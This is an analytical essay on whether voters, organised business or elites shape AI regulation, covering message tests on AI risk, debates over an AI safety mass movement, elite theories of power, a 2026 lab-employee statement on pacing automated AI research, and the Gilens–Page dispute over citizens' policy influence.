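Advocates of AI regulation often treat the gap between polls and laws as a delay. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told supporters that public support often comes before political action, and cited marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as ideas that were popular long before politicians took them up. These examples only partly support that view. Many states have legalised marijuana, but Congress has enacted neither term limits for its own members nor universal health insurance, despite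 decades of favourable polls.

Some activists want to shorten the delay by building a mass movement. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said that a pause was already popular and that his group's job was to turn that popularity into action. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK pointed to British abolitionists, who defeated an industry deeply embedded in the economy. Ending the slave trade took them two decades, and ending slavery took about three more, which is far too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

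In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to learn what would get people to act. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message was therefore shown about 3,500 times. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

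Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce the severe ones.

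The test supports the first half of that recommendation much better than the second. Making people choose between messages ranks the messages, but it can't show whether even the top-ranked one would get anyone to phone a legislator. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Nobody tested whether people who worry about their jobs go on to support audits of frontier models.

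### Leicht's case against raising salience

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts in *Seductive Salience* that this second step would work. He expects AI to become a major political issue, but thinks the resulting politics will have little to do with AI itself. AI's effects spread through complicated systems and are hard to identify, so once job losses from AI become a prominent issue, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause. Politicians will use it in the political fights they already have. The fate of AI bills will then depend on the economy and on whether AI is still useful for talking about older grievances.

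Leicht's main example is the AI bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI safety advocates had helped interest them in the subject, and Leicht grants that this looks like success. But he thinks the two would have turned against AI companies anyway, because the issue fits their campaign against corporate power. He considers their bill unsound and thinks it has almost no chance of passing.

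Leicht does think salience helps people block proposals. The coalition against the moratorium ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear extinction, and its members only had to agree on opposing it. They agree on much less now about what to enact. He also accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution in response to job losses, can't pass without public pressure. He thinks frontier safety is different because a slightly wrong rule can do more harm than good. He wants experts and companies to settle it while it gets little public attention, and to prepare sensible proposals on jobs for the politicians who will soon need them. He admits that this delays the public's say and that this troubles him.

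Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would make these problems worse. Useful policies change as the technology changes, while movements rally around fixed demands and treat changing them as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Members who joined because of jobs or the environment would gradually take over, and politicians could then satisfy them with some other AI law. Opponents could also dismiss real public concern as the product of a few wealthy funders, and blame moderate experts for whatever the most extreme protesters did. Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

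One of his examples is weaker than he suggests. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, yet he says a movement built around that threshold would have an unworkable demand today. An outdated rule can still bind companies, though it may apply to the wrong models.

### The movement-builders' reply

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later, and that whichever constituencies have organised by then will shape the result, leaving out the concerns of experts who didn't take part. He also thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's money and connections by persuasion alone, so they need allies who can bring votes. He expects those allies to be people concerned about jobs, surveillance, children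 and data centres.

Movement-builders answer the charge that a broad coalition would push existential risk aside by saying that it is already at the bottom of the public's list, so there is little to lose. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, describes everyday concerns as side roads to the same destination and says the insiders are stuck. Safety advocates working as insiders helped win testing and transparency requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order.

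The movement is small so far. A San Francisco protest in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Sherman's career also supports Leicht's worry about guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. But Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab points out that radicals sometimes help moderates. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her group credits them with putting home insulation on the agenda, where less confrontational groups made progress.

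Leicht is more convincing on what a mass movement would ask for, and McCoy on why companies would make any concessions at all. Leicht himself tells developers to compromise now because populists will impose something worse later. Developers have reason to heed that warning only if the populists look likely to win, so the quiet negotiations he favors depend partly on the pressure he wants advocates to avoid creating.

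### What voters would get

If voters decide once an issue is prominent, a split between OpenAI and Anthropic might determine whether an obscure bill on audit standards passes, but it should make little difference to a bill on children's chatbots after a widely reported death. Legislators would fear an ad attacking them for voting against the chatbot bill more than they would fear either company's objections. It would count heavily against the voter explanation if bills that prominent still failed whenever the largest developers opposed them, especially in states where one party controls every veto point.

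The explanation also predicts that laws will follow voters' concerns, which are jobs and children, judging by the message test. Frontier duties could still pass as part of a larger AI bill, or after a disaster that makes voters feel severe risks could affect them. Otherwise, voters could defeat a united industry on chatbots or layoffs while the rules for the most capable models did not change.

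## The case that small elites decide

Even when voters aren't paying attention, a few people still have to approve each rule, and they may want something the industry doesn't, so organised business doesn't win automatically. Claims that "elites" decide usually mix two ideas: that the rich (the economic elite) get the policies they want, and that people in key posts (the policy elite) do, whatever they earn. A billionaire who funds think tanks is part of the economic elite even if he never holds office, while the policy elite includes a Commerce Department official who can delay a model's release.

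Neither is the same as organised business. A trade association argues for its members' commercial interests, while a rich individual may spend money against companies he partly owns. One way to tell these kinds of influence apart is to ask what would end them: leaving a post, losing a fortune, or a change of mind by the person's employer. That question has no clear answer for Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and owns billions of dollars of its shares. Statistical studies help little here, because they usually infer the views of the rich from survey answers by people near the 90th percentile of income, a group that includes many professionals such as dentists and hardly any technology investors.

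### Shared institutions

In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued that power lay with the people at the top of the big corporations, the executive branch and the military. He thought the Second World War and the Cold War had drawn these groups together and reduced professional politicians in Congress to a middle level of power. He avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that the rich rule, whereas generals and officials often had some autonomy. He also expected friction among the three groups, since they united only where their interests coincided or in a crisis.

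In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The administration needed no new law to do this, and neither developer could prevent it. That is hard to explain if business decides, but it only partly fits Mills's view, because he expected corporate and security leaders to agree on most of what mattered.

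G. William Domhoff, in *The Class-Domination Theory of Power*, returns the focus to wealth. He distinguishes lobbying, through which companies pursue narrow interests, from a "policy-planning network" that works on broader questions. In this network, foundations pay for research, think tanks turn it into proposals, and discussion groups introduce executives to experts and officials. Some participants later take government jobs. Domhoff counts experts as part of the power elite only if they hold senior jobs in institutions that the upper class controls, and he ranks other experts just below the power elite.

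Domhoff infers power from three indicators: who benefits, who governs and who wins. He finds the case for a group's power convincing only if all three point to it. The first two point to technology investors, since AI has made many of them much richer and the venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs the president's science council. Their record of wins is mixed, because they failed to get the moratorium on state AI laws but have so far avoided a federal frontier statute.

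### Parties as investments

Thomas Ferguson's *Golden Rule* (1995) starts from Downs's observation that following politics takes more time and money than most citizens can spare. Businesses and rich individuals learn much of what they need to know in the course of their work, and they can pay for the rest. A party also needs money to tell voters what it stands for, so a popular position is of little use to it if no major investor will promote it. Ferguson concluded that parties are best understood as blocs of investors, who contribute contacts and public endorsements as well as cash.

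It follows that parties compete openly only on issues that divide large investors. If the investors all agree, voters get no choice on the issue, whatever they tell pollsters. The one exception Ferguson allowed is that ordinary people can become investors by pooling their resources, as industrial unions did in the 1930s. In his account of the New Deal, banks and capital-intensive companies could tolerate Roosevelt's support for unions in return for freer trade because they spent relatively little on labour.

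The counterpart in AI would be investors whose companies lose little from audits and who gain something else from the party that supports audits. AI investors disagree about regulation, so Ferguson's theory implies that the parties should offer voters different frontier AI policies. The theory is less useful for predicting a bill's wording, because a donor who helps elect a friendly senator may never read her amendments.

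### Where poll answers come from

The political scientist John Zaller raised a different possibility in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which is that elites shape the opinions that polls then measure. In his model, as the Social Science Research Council summarises it, people rarely have fixed views on specific issues. They put an answer together when someone asks, using whatever ideas are most salient to them, and many of those ideas come from political leaders through the media. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person both receives and accepts it:

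P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | receive)

Attentive people receive more messages but are better at rejecting the ones that clash with their values. Suppose a message reaches 10% of inattentive people and 90% of those accept it, so it changes the minds of 9% of the group. If it reaches 50% of moderately attentive people and 60% of those accept it, it changes the minds of 30%. If it reaches 90% of very attentive people and 20% of those accept it, it changes the minds of 18%. In this example, moderately attentive people are the most likely to change their minds.

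The public tends to follow political leaders when both parties agree, especially people who pay close attention to politics, but attentive partisans move apart when leaders split along party lines. Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with an example from 1971, when President Nixon unexpectedly introduced wage and price controls and commentators of all political persuasions praised them. Support for the controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight.

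The 89% support for disclosure in Verasight's survey could therefore partly reflect calls for it from company leaders and politicians. If so, a legislature that followed the poll would be following elites indirectly. The theory also implies that attentive Republicans should have turned against regulation once Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", which Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September. Yet 54% of Republicans said in October that Washington does too little to regulate AI, which fits poorly with a strong version of the theory. Trump may still have persuaded some Republicans, but only repeated polls that also measure attention could show this.

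In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller maintains that his model is still sound but concedes that his earlier book understated the force of opinions that elites can't easily shape. Fear of losing a job to a machine may be one of them.

### Experts and uncertainty

Officials depend on experts most when they can't tell what a policy would do. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. When governments faced a possible threat to the ozone layer, they could do little with raw data until experts interpreted it. These experts could frame the problem and propose the remedy, and those who took posts in government could make their influence last.

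According to Haas, experts affected the form of particular policies, but the distribution of power still determined how far governments followed their advice. A study of the postwar economic settlement in the same issue found that experts could agree only on matters far removed from the main political dispute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that later research mostly looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time, which makes it hard to know how often experts fail.

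Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are the obvious candidates in AI. Both warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and he led one of the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice. The drafting role fits Haas's account well because legislators had left the details open.

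But AI scientists as a whole don't form an epistemic community. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the extinction warnings. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, while the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued against it. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked an expert group that included Li for advice on what to do next. The field also lacks common standards of evidence. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems.

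### Accelerationists and safety funders

Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of being a small, rich network with improper influence. Sacks blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His opponents say that the president listens to a handful of billionaires.

Those who argue that small elites decide have a point about access. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and leading accelerationist (someone who wants rapid AI development with few new rules), backed Trump in 2024. That December, he told the journalist Bari Weiss he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Sacks joined the White House as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Huang took a call from Trump while onstage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarmism about AI.

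The safety side also has a well-funded network. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fellows who advise a legislator from inside the office have better access than most lobbyists.

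In both cases, access may result from agreement rather than cause it. Trump presumably chose Sacks because he liked his views, and an office that takes on an AI fellow is probably already interested in the subject. Neither network wins consistently. The accelerationists couldn't stop the administration from restricting models in the summer of 2026, and safety advocates couldn't save Biden's executive order or SB 1047.

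Financial motives don't distinguish the two sides either, since Andreessen's and Sacks's firms invest in AI companies and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Better evidence of elite influence would be a record of what an official wanted before and after meeting one of these people, or a clause that a fellow added and the legislator would otherwise have left out.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

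On July 28, 2026, employees of rival developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI's capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

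An early copy of the statement listed 1,171 signers, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count relayed by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 546 signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Those are roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, as estimated from LinkedIn. Most employees therefore didn't sign, but many of the most senior researchers did. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

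Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote, in a comment quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, that it is by default in each company's interest "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off otherwise. This is true of a company acting alone, but the same company may still benefit from a rule that binds everyone. Suppose two developers each earn 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down, while a developer that races alone earns 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would gain from a rule that slowed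 them equally. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to in its headline.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements are therefore compatible with self-interest. The signatures from people at Google and Meta are better evidence that insiders act independently of their firms, because neither company had endorsed the statement. Signing may have carried little risk, however, since chief scientists signed openly in 2026. Six of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who signed an earlier letter had withheld their names, The Hill reported. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

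By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for regulation and independent testing. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, pointed out to the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight by that centre. They were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. An auditor selected by the developer has a reason to please it, which is a more specific ground for suspicion than the general charge that safety talk is good for business. Asked about its motives, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years.

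None of this shows that the insiders had much power over the result. Trump was still dismissing the need for new AI regulation two months after they published their statement. Their signatures may have had more influence in Washington than the 50,000 on a Future of Life Institute letter about superintelligence, which the AI Safety Newsletter described as the work of a bipartisan coalition. But neither document has led to a binding federal rule.

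### Which elite wins

Powerful people take both sides of almost every AI bill, so some elite gets its way whatever happens. The elite explanation can attribute a veto to investors' influence on the governor and a signature to Bengio's, so it predicts neither result. Domhoff also concedes that when elites disagree, voters have more chance to restrain the wealthy or to choose which elites have most influence. Divisions among AI's elites could therefore support the voter explanation.

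An elite theory can predict which rules become law only if researchers name the relevant people and record their positions before the vote. *Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002* partly did this by coding the policy preferences of the Council on Foreign Relations, a leading discussion group, to test Domhoff's ideas about the policy-planning network. A similar study of AI could record where the main funders, think tanks and scientists stood on each of the six duties, from safety plans to suspension powers, and compare those positions with the laws that followed.

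The theory also needs to specify whose opinion counts most. A sensible guess is the person who controls the next veto point, followed by the advisers that person chose. If that is right, replacing the person should change the outcome even when companies and public opinion stay the same. California will provide a test in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office and a new governor faces much the same companies and voters. The test will be imperfect because voters will have chosen the new governor, so a different decision could reflect what they wanted.

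Haas's account predicts, more narrowly, that experts will have most influence on technical details, early on, before officials have settled views or the parties have taken sides. The clearest evidence for this would be a law that adopted an expert group's recommendation on a point where the leading developers had asked for something else and few voters were paying attention. If officials with very different advisers kept writing the same rules, that would count against the elite explanation.

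## Whether average citizens have any influence of their own: the statistical dispute

To separate the influence of voters, companies and the rich, researchers need many policy proposals and a record of where each group stood on each one. Gilens and Page (2014) put all three groups into one statistical model in *Testing Theories of American Politics* and concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on federal policy. If they are right, the large majorities in Verasight's survey will do little for AI safety rules unless organised groups or the affluent want the same thing. Critics have disputed the conclusion ever since, most recently Peter Enns (2026), who argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the data can't support it.

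### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and his assistants collected questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 on whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. One from 1986, for example, was about cutting Medicare spending by $700 million. They excluded constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and proposals with an ambiguous outcome, which left 1,779 questions. They then checked news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether the government made each change within four years.

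Survey companies record income in different brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to each question's answers to estimate support at specific income percentiles. Support at the 50th percentile represents the views of the average citizen, and support at the 90th represents those of the economic elite.

For organised groups, he started with the lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as the most powerful in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, which made 43 in all. His team recorded whether each group was strongly or somewhat for a proposal, or strongly or somewhat against it. Net interest-group alignment is then:

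ln(strongly for + 0.5 × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + 0.5 × somewhat against + 1)

The logarithms make each additional group on a side count for less than the one before. A second strong supporter raises the index by 0.41, but an eleventh raises it by only 0.09. The added 1 is there because zero has no logarithm. Baumgartner and colleagues had found that a simpler count of this kind tracked a much fuller measure of lobbying resources fairly well.

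### What they found

On its own, each of the three measures predicts whether the government adopts a proposal. When all three are in the same model, a rise of one standard deviation in support among the affluent goes with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in adoption. The figure is 0.16 for group alignment but only 0.01 for support among average citizens.

With the views of average citizens and organised groups held at neutral, the government adopts about 18% of the proposals that one in five affluent people favour and about 45% of those that four in five favour. With the views of average citizens and the affluent held at neutral, adoption rises from 16% when five groups strongly oppose a proposal and none support it to 47% when groups are strongly in favour. But with the views of the affluent and organised groups held constant, adoption stays at around 30% whether a small minority or a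 large majority of average citizens favour a proposal.

The model's three measures together account for about 7% of the variation in outcomes (R-squared = 0.074), so they are a poor guide to whether any single bill will pass. Even when affluent citizens and organised groups both strongly favoured a proposal, the government adopted it only 56% of the time.

These figures show a clear status quo bias. Changes that 80% of the public wanted came about only 43% of the time, and those with a narrow majority about 30% of the time. Even when at least 80% of affluent people wanted a change, they got it only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for people on middle incomes with the same level of agreement. Going by this record, a frontier AI bill with 80% support in the polls would have been more likely to fail than to pass, even if no company had opposed it.

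### A united industry and a split one

Frontier developers often disagree about a bill, so it matters how the index treats disagreement. The table applies the formula to groups that all hold strong views.

| Groups for | Groups against | Index | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1.79 | 16% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.92 | about 23% |
| 2 | 3 | −0.29 | about 28% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | about 30% |
| 5 | 0 | +1.79 | 47% |

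The 23% and 28% are straight-line estimates between the figures that Gilens and Page give for united opposition and for the neutral point.

A group that changes sides moves the index much more than one that falls silent. If one of five opponents drops out, the index rises from −1.79 to −1.61. If it becomes a supporter instead, the index rises to −0.92, because the formula gives the most weight to the first group on a side. In this model, an even split removes the net opposition to a bill without adding net support. It nearly doubles the predicted chance of adoption compared with united opposition, but to no more than 30%.

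The table illustrates the AI case but can't predict it, mainly because Gilens and Page had almost no examples of split industries. When at least one business group took a position, another business group took the opposite one less than 5% of the time. An index of zero usually meant that none of the listed groups had taken a side, which happened on 422 of the 1,779 proposals. On roughly 120 others, equal numbers of groups were for and against. The 30% therefore mostly describes proposals that the big lobbies ignored, and it may be a bad guide to one that OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting over.

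The index also counts associations and whole industries rather than individual companies, and it weights every group equally, including a trillion-dollar company's lobby. All the proposals were federal, while most of the frontier AI laws that have passed are state laws.

### Business groups and membership groups

Gilens and Page also split the organised groups into business groups and mass-based groups, such as unions, the National Rifle Association and AARP, which represents older people. The coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups. On the 369 proposals where both kinds took a position, it was 0.48 for business groups and 0.09 for mass-based groups, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

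Yet the average business group was no more influential than the average membership group. Business had more influence overall because roughly twice as many business groups were active on each issue. Some of that advantage comes from how the list was compiled. Gilens added the ten industries because he thought *Fortune* had neglected major business interests, and adding ten more citizens' groups might have produced a smaller gap.

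Neither business groups nor mass-based groups represented average citizens well. Business groups' positions correlated slightly negatively with average citizens' preferences (−0.10), and mass-based groups' positions correlated slightly positively (0.12). Unions and AARP tended to side with the average citizen, but gun owners' groups tended not to.

Business groups' positions did not correlate with what affluent people wanted. Gilens and Page suggest that the affluent generally want lower government spending, while defence contractors, hospitals and farmers lobby for spending that benefits them. This is a good reason to treat organised business and economic elites as separate explanations. A statistical model can also separate the influence of business from that of the public fairly easily, because the two so often wanted different things.

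### How often average and affluent citizens disagree

The influence of average citizens is much harder to separate from that of affluent ones. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined Gilens's data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%, or about 98 wins to 87. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

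This record is hard to reconcile with headlines about oligarchy, but it doesn't show that the two groups had equal influence. In these disputes, people on middle incomes were more likely than the affluent to want policy left as it was. Because of status quo bias, they would have had a good share of their wins even if Congress had ignored them. The data also count some disputes several times. At least nine of the survey questions were about the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, and each counts as a separate win for the affluent.

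In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns had already used the overlap to make a broader argument. If average and affluent citizens rank policies in much the same order, average citizens get roughly the government they want even if lawmakers listen only to the affluent. Gilens replied that year in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He and Page had pointed out in 2014 that the two groups disagree on important subjects, including taxes, trade and the regulation of corporations.

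The two positions are compatible, because Enns was writing about who gets the policies they want and Gilens about who causes those policies. Anyone trying to predict AI rules needs to know the cause. If average citizens get what they want only by coincidence, that lasts only as long as the two groups agree, and they have sometimes disagreed about corporate regulation.

### Can a regression tell the two groups apart?

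An early critic of Gilens and Page used a simulation to test whether their method could detect influence by average citizens. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a coefficient of 0.41, against 0.76 for the affluent, and ran the same kind of regression. In more than 20% of the trials, the estimate for average citizens was near zero. If the simulation was right, Gilens and Page could have found their estimate of 0.03 in a country where average citizens had considerable influence.

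Gilens responded in 2016 that two steps in the simulation had produced this result. First, the critic had converted a continuous outcome to a yes or no, which shrank the effect from 0.41 to 0.30 before the test began. Second, the critic had kept only the 5% or so of artificial data sets in which each measure's simple association with policy was close to the real one, and in those the average estimate for citizens was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero.

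Gilens made the stronger argument in that exchange. He was also right that a high correlation between two predictors makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. The 0.03 estimate for average citizens had a standard error of 0.08, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.19, far below the 0.76 estimate for the affluent.

But the exchange did not address a more serious problem. The same survey supplies the estimates for both income groups, so a slanted question will push both up or down together. Gilens and Page tried to remove this shared error, and their correction lowered the correlation between the two groups from 0.94 to 0.78. The simulation and Gilens's reply both took the corrected figure as given. Enns shows that the near-zero estimate for average citizens depends heavily on the size of the shared error, which nobody can observe, and he argues that Gilens and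 Page almost certainly overestimated it. The small standard error therefore understates the uncertainty, because it measures only uncertainty within the model and leaves out doubts about the correction.

### Simpson's paradox

The finding had seemed more secure because Gilens had also reached it by a different method in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He kept only the policies on which support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points, reasoning that only these could show which group lawmakers followed. Among the 723 policies on which the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed that much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the low-income group.

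The method can go badly wrong, even though it sounds like common sense and resembles the advice to look at cases where the public and industry disagree. A reader commenting on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026) suggested an illustration with four invented policies. In it, lawmakers weigh two groups equally, so a policy's chance of adoption is the average of the groups' support.

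| Policy | Support in group A | Support in group B | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, more support from either group goes with a higher chance of adoption. The groups disagree only on policies 2 and 3. From policy 2 to policy 3, support rises from 30% to 70% in group A and falls by the same amount in group B, while the chance of adoption stays at 50%. A researcher looking only at these two policies would conclude that lawmakers ignore both groups, although they listen to both equally.

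The real data are lopsided, so the method shows the affluent as powerful and the poor as powerless. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a data set disappears or reverses in the combined data. The two parts here are the policies that the affluent like more than the poor do and the policies that the poor like more. Within each part, adoption becomes more likely as support rises in either income group.

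Three features of the data hide this pattern for the poor when the parts are combined. The policies that the affluent like more pass more often, and there are more of them. They also tend to have low support among the poor, because if 95% of the poor favour a policy, support among the affluent can't be more than ten points higher. Combining the parts therefore puts many adopted policies at the low end of support among the poor, which flattens the line for the poor. The same policies are at the high end of support among the affluent, which makes the line for the affluent steeper.

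To check whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns created 1,000 artificial data sets that resembled the real one, except that lawmakers gave the poor and the affluent equal weight, with a true coefficient of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data.

Enns then reanalyzed the same 723 real policies with an added variable for which group liked each policy more. The coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He found a similar pattern for people on middle incomes. Matching the two parts to cover the same levels of support also removed the evidence that lawmakers ignored the lower-income groups.

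Other researchers had used Gilens's approach to compare the influence of men and women. It implied that women's preferences had no effect on federal policy, or even a negative one, which should have raised suspicion because women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. Enns traces this result to the same paradox.

### Why the correction doesn't prove influence

Enns himself warns against reading the 0.33 as proof that the poor have influence. Suppose lawmakers follow group A alone, and a policy's chance of adoption equals A's support. Group A supports two policies more than B does (50% and 80%, against B's 20% and 50%). Group B supports two others more than A does (50% and 80%, against A's 20% and 50%).

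In this example, group B has no influence, but its support happens to rise whenever group A's does. Within each pair, B's support rises by 30 points and so does the chance of adoption, so separating the pairs would wrongly make B look influential. The combined data would give the right answer, because they show no overall relationship between B's support and adoption.

Enns found the same thing in a second set of simulations. When he made lawmakers completely ignore either the poor or the affluent, his corrected analysis still produced a coefficient of about 0.31 for the ignored group. The two groups' preferences are too similar for this method to show whether lawmakers follow one group or both.

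Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. Even in Enns's analysis, a policy is more likely to pass if the affluent like it more than the poor do. Gelman thought this was close to what people had already taken from Gilens, and that most readers took "politicians listen to the rich" to be about relative influence. Enns replied that much of the press coverage had taken literally the claim that average citizens have no influence.

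Enns also doubts that this pattern is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favoured the Medicare cut. By this pattern, the higher support among the affluent gave the cut a better chance of passing, even though most of them opposed it.

His example shows that the pattern is an odd kind of advantage, but Gelman's doubt is still reasonable. Among policies with equal support from the affluent, Enns's own estimates put the odds of adoption about twice as high for those the affluent like more than the poor do as for those the poor like more. If lawmakers gave some weight to both groups, the policies the poor like more would have the higher odds. The political scientist Robert Erikson has suggested that the policies poor people favour face a harder political environment, which could include organised groups and legislators' own opinions. If so, lawmakers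 may not be weighing the views of income groups at all, and the poor still end up with less of what they want.

Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the article, but that doesn't mean Gilens agrees with it. Enns co-founded Verasight and is its chief data scientist, so he has a professional stake in public opinion mattering. That is a reason to check his work, though not to dismiss it, and he has published his data and code.

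### What survives

The estimate for organised groups has held up best. Enns ran a model that included the same groups as Gilens and Page but treated the public as a single body instead of dividing it by income. With all measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance. These coefficients come from a different type of regression, so their sizes can't be compared with Gilens and Page's, but in both analyses business groups' positions predict policy when the public's preferences are held fixed.

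They disagree about the public, and the choice of comparison matters more here than the arithmetic. The public includes the affluent, and its preferences have a correlation of 0.95 with theirs. Gilens and Page could therefore say that the 3.11 reflects the influence of the affluent, and no analysis of these data could prove them wrong. The same objection doesn't work for business groups, because their positions are almost unrelated to the public's. The evidence therefore fits poorly with the claim that only organised business matters, since lawmakers appear to respond to at least some part of the public.

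A study of California legislators avoids some of these problems by using residents' actual votes instead of survey answers. The study, by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington and cited by Enns, compared legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. It did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. However, a match between legislators' and residents' votes doesn't show that the residents influenced the legislators. The state is relevant here because its legislators have also fought over some of the most important frontier AI bills.

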